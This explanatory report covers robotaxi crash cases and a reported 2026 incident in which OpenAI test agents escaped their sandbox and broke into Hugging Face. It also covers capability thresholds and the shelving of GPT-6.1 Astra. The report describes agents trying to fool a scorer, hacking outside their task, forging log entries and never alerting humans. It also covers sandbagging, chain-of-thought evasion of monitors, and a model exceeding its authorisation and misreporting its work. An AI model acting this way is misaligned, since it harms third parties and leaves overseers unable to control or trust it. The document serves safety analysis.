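In 2023 Waymo's main rival in San Francisco was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started a routine for pulling out of traffic after a crash. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

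Cruise's staff met officials the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had left officials to notice the dragging themselves. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

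On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe for the public and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. Cruise's chief executive resigned the same month. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

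Crash statistics alone would not have led to this decision. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one crash with a serious injury every five million miles. Cruise had driven about that far without anyone at the wheel, so a single such crash did not show that its cars were worse than average. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, which is less often than human drivers have serious crashes of any kind. Cruise had also claimed that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars had roughly half as many collisions as human drivers.

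The DMV still had good reasons to give the one event more weight. Any of Cruise's cars could have started the same routine with a person underneath, and a human driver who had just hit someone would be very unlikely to drive on to clear the lane. The concealment mattered even more, because regulators can't tell whether a neural network is safe by inspecting it and so depend on what the company reports. After Cruise left the worst part out of its account of one collision, officials had less reason to trust its other reports, including the crash statistics it had supplied.

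### When to stop a fleet

The school-bus fault had injured nobody when officials in Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November 2025 the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether the company had done so, in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service and said its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). There was already reason to doubt this, because five of the 19 incidents in the district's letter had happened after Waymo assured the district that updates would solve the problem, as The Robot Report noted.

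A rough calculation favours letting Waymo's cars keep driving at school travel times. If they drove 300,000 miles a week in Austin, 15 percent of them at those times, a ban would have removed 360,000 miles over the eight weeks from the first known event to the end of the update. If average human drivers had driven those miles instead, Waymo's crash figures imply about one extra injury crash and 0.07 extra serious-injury crashes. There were some 19 illegal passes, so the ban would have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if at least 1 in 270 such passes would have led to a serious injury.

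For human drivers, the chance is far lower. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services has bus drivers count illegal passes of school buses for a day, and from those counts it estimates roughly 40 million a year nationwide. Only a few children die in them each year.

But a robotaxi that passes a school bus may not be comparable to a person who does. Until Waymo's engineers found the cause, nobody knew whether the same fault would also make a car misjudge a child. Waymo says that its cars' pedestrian detection worked fully throughout. The record cannot prove this, because 25 passes without an injury show only that fewer than about 1 in 8 would injure someone. A ban at school travel times would have been such a small burden that it was the better choice while the cause was unknown, and again when incidents continued after the fix.

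Stopping the whole fleet is much harder to justify. If human drivers had taken over all the trips, at two million miles a week, there would have been about six more injury crashes each week and a serious one every two or three weeks. The real figures would be lower, because some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home. Regulators could not rely on a calculation like this for Cruise, because they had lost confidence in the company's own information.

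The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that California's freeway order lets Waymo's service continue on ordinary streets. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it is no evidence that the order makes travel more dangerous. Road workers stand a few feet from fast traffic, and the first correction had not kept the cars out of their lanes. Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

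## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company disclosed that an intruder had got into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to a system of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out actions on a computer. The company did not know who had launched them. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was running an internal test of their hacking ability.

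In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must use a known weakness in a target program to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure its models' maximum hacking ability.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), sets out what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text.

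### From a message board to a break-in

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, some began leaving messages for one another in a service that supplied software to all of them. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent.

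Roughly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Within 13 hours of first running a command on one of the company's machines, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped, including all eleven that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them but could not identify it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

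OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 of the separate processing units ("workers") that handle datasets uploaded to Hugging Face. The agents also took passwords, access keys, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million. On the five-level scale of Saeri and colleagues, the attack was level 1 for physical harm and, if that cost counts as part of the loss, level 3 ("substantial") for financial harm.

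Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort real alarms from noise. Its staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran a freely downloadable model on their own machines.

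OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face access keys among those agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled the keys as stolen.

### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness an agent has to use cannot produce the secret string. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

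Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out what the secret strings were. But they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any string obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of this effort, and that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers.

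OpenAI's report instead says the agents' motive was to find solutions online. The evidence is consistent with both motives. Wijk and colleagues looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The reasoning mentioned getting at the scorer or information about it in 97 cases, and finding solutions or other agents' past attempts in 89. The scorer was the main reason for around 60 of the agents, and solutions were for roughly 30. An AI system classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely.

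OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have submitted the strings on the first night and passed. Someone assessing the test's risks beforehand might have listed "agents escape to steal the answers", but would probably not have thought of agents attacking another company to get round a safeguard that did not exist.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded that as manipulating a person. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none alerted one.

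### Reading reasons from logs

All of this comes from the agents' logs, which include their chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a task. The agents were often blunt there about cheating. But the model is opaque, so the reasons stated there may not be the ones that produced the action. The investigators also could not run further tests on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

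The investigators also had too much text to read themselves. There were about 1,300 logs, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, or 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read everything. So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a long time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

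Agents had developed ways to make the logs show different actions from the ones they took, and about 7 percent of the logs contained such false entries. The false entries that investigators found were small, obvious trials, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

The public description of the incident kept changing as evidence came in. OpenAI later added the limited use of four accounts on other companies' services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. METR thinks a full inquiry should also trace the behaviour to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigation did not cover that question, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

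### Two months of warnings

The attack had precursors. Agents in training at OpenAI first used the software service to leave one another notes in mid-May. On 26 May, agents got onto the internet and created pages on Hugging Face through other people's accounts. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

On 27 June a security alarm led staff to ExploitGym agents using the message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought the software service down. Staff repairing it discovered that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the flaw, wiped the message board and allowed hacking tests to resume on 7 July. Within about a day, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw.

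Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for security incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. They treated the July outage as a fault in one piece of software. The agents still looked for a way out when a task was impossible, as they had in May.

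OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but a test on a known incident doesn't show what the monitoring would miss in a future one.

### Similar incidents

Other developers' models also broke into real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the largest such disclosure. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions similar disclosures by Meta. OpenAI had another escape in September.

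| Developer | What happened | When | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April 2026, disclosed 30 July | Malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| Meta | Models got into real organisations' systems during tests | 2026 | Unauthorised access |
| OpenAI | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 20 September 2026 | Limited access, which OpenAI says it contained |

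More events have occurred than such a table suggests. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The pauses in training

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. It expected the safeguards to add an average of 20 percent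 to the computing needed for parts of training.

Some work stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* that a significant number of jobs would remain paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

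Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It described these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's second pause followed the September escape, which happened 23 days after the large run restarted. The pause lasted 11 days. Training and internal use of the company's most advanced models resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially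 exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

The 11-day pause was worthwhile because it exposed flaws that had survived the August overhaul. Those flaws also show that the end of the first pause was weak evidence that OpenAI's defences were adequate. Both times, OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough to start again. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

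### Precursor analysis

Nobody died in any of these incidents, so the important question is how close they came to something much worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has asked this about reactor incidents since 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also misunderstood the problem at first. They found it in time, with the reactor at low power, but the lesson was not passed on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

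The NRC's analysts take a mathematical model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the incident as failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, leaving the reactor core damaged. Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator fails 1 time in 50, and the crew then fail to restore power soon enough 1 time in 20, the chance of core damage is:

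1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

An incident counts as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding up the chances for a year's incidents gives a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents they would have caused on average. The NRC can thus learn about very rare accidents from incidents that happen every year. In 2002, for example, staff at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's steel lid down to its thin inner lining. Nothing had leaked through the hole, but the NRC put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

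The same sum for AI is easy to write down. Suppose agents break out of tests and into other organisations five times a year, and each time there is a 0.1 percent chance that the incident would have gone on to a disaster:

5 × 0.1% = 0.5% a year

If the chance is 1 percent each time, the result is:

5 × 1% = 5% a year

The first figure means one disaster every 200 years on average, and the second means one every 20. The chance of at least one disaster in a decade would be about 5 percent or 40 percent, respectively. The estimate also depends on how incidents are counted. If each of the 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted were a separate incident with a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the total chance would be close to 10 percent. Better reporting can improve the count, but nobody has a sound way to choose between 0.1 percent and 1 percent.

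For a reactor, that choice depends on a list of the remaining safeguards and records of how often each one fails. For the Hugging Face attack, nobody can complete the list. The sudden end of hundreds of agents did the most to slow the attack, and its cause is unknown. Hugging Face's defenders were another safeguard, but they had never faced such an attack. The agents' own restraint was also a safeguard. One agent had a key that would have let it shut down or delete running machines at Hugging Face, and it decided not to. An analyst would need to know how often an agent in that position decides otherwise, which is close to the question that the August investigation left out.

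The people who know the case best disagree about how alarming it was. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very long working times and messages from other agents. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last one. OpenAI has some evidence for its view from preliminary tests, in which its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This is reassuring about those products, but much less so about OpenAI's research environments, where the company deliberately removes such protections and where both of its escapes took place.

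An estimate for one AI system might not hold for another. The NRC can combine incidents from dozens of reactors that share a few basic designs and change slowly. Ten AI incidents provide less information than ten from similar reactors because the models and the conditions they run under vary more. The research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. A different internal model took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and three Anthropic models were involved in that company's first three break-ins. The agents also had different tasks, tools and amounts of working time, and in OpenAI's data those with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board.

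Developers could estimate part of the missing number by building a sealed copy of a network like Hugging Face's, giving agents the access they had in July, and counting how often they delete something or tamper with files that other people download. If 3,000 runs produced no such act, the rule of three would put the rate for that model and set-up below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the agents might behave differently if they could tell that the network was a copy, and OpenAI would have to unlock the research model to test it.

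### Small accidents and large ones

If small incidents sometimes grow into disasters, reducing the small ones should make disasters rarer. Safety managers have long believed a version of this. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident with a serious injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People draw this as a triangle with the serious accident at the top, and many companies concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce serious ones in proportion. Later researchers could not check the ratio because they could not find Heinrich's records.

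Injury figures at BP's oil refinery in Texas City improved in the years before 23 March 2005. That day, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped from a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker examined BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

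Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and strained backs, which have different causes from explosions. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of having been fatal, and overfills a tower once a year, with a 1-in-100 chance of an explosion that kills 15. The expected deaths are:

100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year from minor accidents

1 × 1/100 × 15 = 0.15 a year from explosions

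If the managers halve the number of minor injuries, their injury record looks twice as good, but expected deaths fall by only 3 percent. If they instead halve the number of overfilled towers, expected deaths fall by 47 percent, but the injury record barely changes.

Heinrich applied his ratio only to accidents of the same kind. This claim is narrower than the one companies took from him, and it holds up better. Texas City had smaller events of the same kind before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack and notes that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most start-ups. These events did not affect the injury rate because nobody was hurt.

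A small event is a warning of a large accident if it involves the same first steps and the failure of one of the safeguards against that accident. By this standard, the fact that a chatbot invents court cases is weak evidence about whether an agent will break out of a test, and a company could halve its chatbot's errors without making an attack like July's any less likely. The message board in May and the agents' control of the software service in June were warnings of such an attack, though they had done OpenAI almost no harm.

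OpenAI found others when it reviewed its training records. In one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common over time. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. A developer could track both during training, much as a refinery can track how often its towers overfill.

Such figures can mislead if developers train models to improve them. If a developer penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. Recorded warnings would then fall while the risk stayed the same. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought.

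OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alarms like the one in June. If its safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, it now expects them to pause the activity. This will sometimes stop harmless work, but the hours of computing lost to a paused test are worth little compared with the millions of dollars that the investigation of the July attack probably cost.

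## OpenAI's release decision on GPT-6 Astra

There are no records of AI systems killing thousands of people, so developers cannot estimate the chance of such an event the way Waymo estimates its crash rate. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, instead describe an ability that would make a very large harm possible, test each new model for it, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called a capability threshold.

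In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to cross the company's highest threshold for hacking. It released the model with restrictions two days later, and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before the end of the month.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. On the five-level scale of Saeri and colleagues, thousands of deaths are level 4 and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage are level 5, so OpenAI's threshold is relatively low for deaths and high for economic damage. Equating 2,000 victims with $200 billion implies $100 million per victim, a thousand times the figure implied by the minimum for level 5.

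OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five conditions. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. That harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to repair. The harm in the Dutch benefits scandal would have been too small and too slow to qualify. Requiring a measurement is practical, but it means that the strictest rules apply only to abilities for which somebody has a workable test. OpenAI puts some other worrying abilities, such as sabotaging safeguards, on a research list with looser commitments.

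Three areas currently meet the conditions, each with a High and a Critical level:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
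| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because a model can do damage before release, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed on a smaller scale. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

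The process begins with automated tests, and scores set in advance indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Specialists can then investigate further. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI's own leaders reviews the results and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

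### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In early August, a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra showed a large increase in hacking ability. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, and set up automatic monitoring of Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent.

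OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the two-week pause in training and also announces that the Preparedness Framework will change. The company does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 version still applied.

OpenAI then announced the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Customers began to get access to Astra on 3 September, but only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other people who defend computer systems were to get that access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On 5 November OpenAI announced a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, according to the news list on its *Safety* page.

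It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. It delayed parts of Astra's training for weeks but continued smaller-scale work throughout. Its framework describes safeguards for the High level but leaves the Critical standard to be specified later. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI had done so.

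OpenAI's August and September announcements list many safeguards, such as isolated test environments and monitors that can stop a task, but not the minimum results those safeguards had to achieve. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, but does not say what rate would have been too low. The framework calls for such minimums when the company chooses its safeguards, so OpenAI may have set them internally. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI set its criteria before it saw the results.

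### What outsiders could check

The evidence that Astra has dangerous abilities is strong. It scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a web page. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control.

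A working attack proves that the model has the ability, and the people who maintain the affected software can confirm the new flaws once OpenAI reports them. But the threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI described attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so it seems to have interpreted the threshold cautiously. Outsiders could not repeat the second test, which is internal, and ordinary customers did not have the version that produced these results.

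It is much harder to check whether the safeguards are good enough. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and added bait that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took the bait in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But in a different simulation, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks more often than Sol. These attacks tamper with software that other people install, and the institute counted cases where nobody had asked for one and the targets lay outside the model's task (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, 2026).

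| Simulated test, usual cyber safeguards off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tries to attack security systems around a very hard task | 56% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute: completes an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The institute tested a pre-release version, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also modelled its bait on an incident it already knew about, which may be another reason. If training had taught Astra to resist that kind of temptation, a perfect score would be weak evidence of how it handles other kinds. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, to explain how the bait test relates to training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

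The institute's result deserves more weight than the zero in deciding whether Astra was safe to release. OpenAI's evidence covers more ordinary work, including a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is good news for everyday use, but severe harm could come from a rare task on which the model behaves badly.

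### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it would not. The model was supposed to handle longer tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), an article based on a Wall Street Journal report.

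Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, gave two reasons, quoted in The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. The model did not stay reliably within what users had authorised, and it fell short in how it reported its work back to them. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) connects the first fault to a feature that OpenAI wanted. Its developers had designed the model not to give up easily when it met an obstacle, and in one test it tried to use a service it had no permission for. Persistence on blocked tasks had also led agents to attack Hugging Face. (The Citizen says the British institute tested GPT-6.1 Astra, but The Next Web names GPT-6 Astra.)

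The capability thresholds could not have led to this decision, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the top level for cybersecurity and its successor had no higher level to reach. The change was in how the model tended to use its abilities. OpenAI assesses such behaviour as part of its safeguards, and here it stopped a commercially important release because of that assessment. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high" but gave no number for it in the remarks The Citizen quotes.

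Origo reports that OpenAI may still train GPT-6 Astra's base further and build later models from it. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Nuclear plant operators have long written them. OpenAI wants documents of this kind before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as something to work towards.

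In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* also reports that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company was holding back.

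### Why a test cannot rule an ability out

Developers have to find out what a neural network can do by giving it tasks and seeing which ones it completes. An engineer can calculate the load at which a crane will fail from the thickness and strength of its steel, but nobody can calculate a network's abilities from its weights, because they are opaque. Completing a task proves that the network has the ability, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

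OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by testing versions that rarely refuse and giving them the best tools available. It still treats the results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to act on "cannot rule out", as it did in August, instead of waiting for proof. The company had been less careful with the research model behind the July attack. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When safeguards depend on a model's estimated ability, an estimate that is too low leaves the company without protection it needs.

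A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to do so. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its written chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they are not evidence that Astra hides its abilities without being told to. But they make a low score and an innocent-looking chain of thought less reassuring than they were with Sol.

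A further difficulty is that tools and settings change what a model can do. In late September, for example, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously. Astra's earlier results do not show how it behaves after working alone for a week. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the system card. Its framework requires a new assessment when a change in use means the old one is no longer reasonably applicable, but the company decides when that is the case.

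### Anthropic's levels and its promise to pause

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also uses capability thresholds. Its CB-1 level covers models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could significantly help make new weapons capable of much more damage than past catastrophes. The two levels correspond roughly to High and Critical in OpenAI's framework.

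In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly increase well-resourced attackers' ability to cause harm, but that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both conclusions can be right, since a model may speed up a skilled team's work without enabling the team to make a new kind of weapon. But the threshold depends on how much help counts as significant, and careful reviewers could disagree about that.

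In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, so the promise lapses when competition makes shortcuts most tempting.

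OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

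Written promises were a poor predictor of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI twice paused some of its most valuable training, and Anthropic decided to delay the start of training new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic told TechCrunch that its decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### How much harm does a safeguard prevent?

Critics of capability thresholds object that a capability is not a risk. A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to measure how much harm those safeguards prevent or how much is left. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the framework's current version, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

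Astra's refusal rate illustrates the difficulty. The model refused 91.5 percent of the hacking requests in OpenAI's tests and Sol refused 59 percent, so the share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, nearly a fivefold improvement. (Sol's score may be unusually low, because OpenAI designed prompts in its jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models.) An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts got past Astra would be:

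1 − 0.915ⁿ

| Attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The new safeguard prevents four in five successes by attackers who try once, but only about one in a hundred by those who try fifty times. The second figure assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not, since a trick that fails once may fail every time. OpenAI also has filters outside the model and can act against suspicious accounts, so attackers' true success rates could be far lower. An attacker who gets an answer must still reach a target and do damage before anyone intervenes. Without estimates for all these steps, nobody can convert the 91.5 percent figure into a number of attacks prevented.

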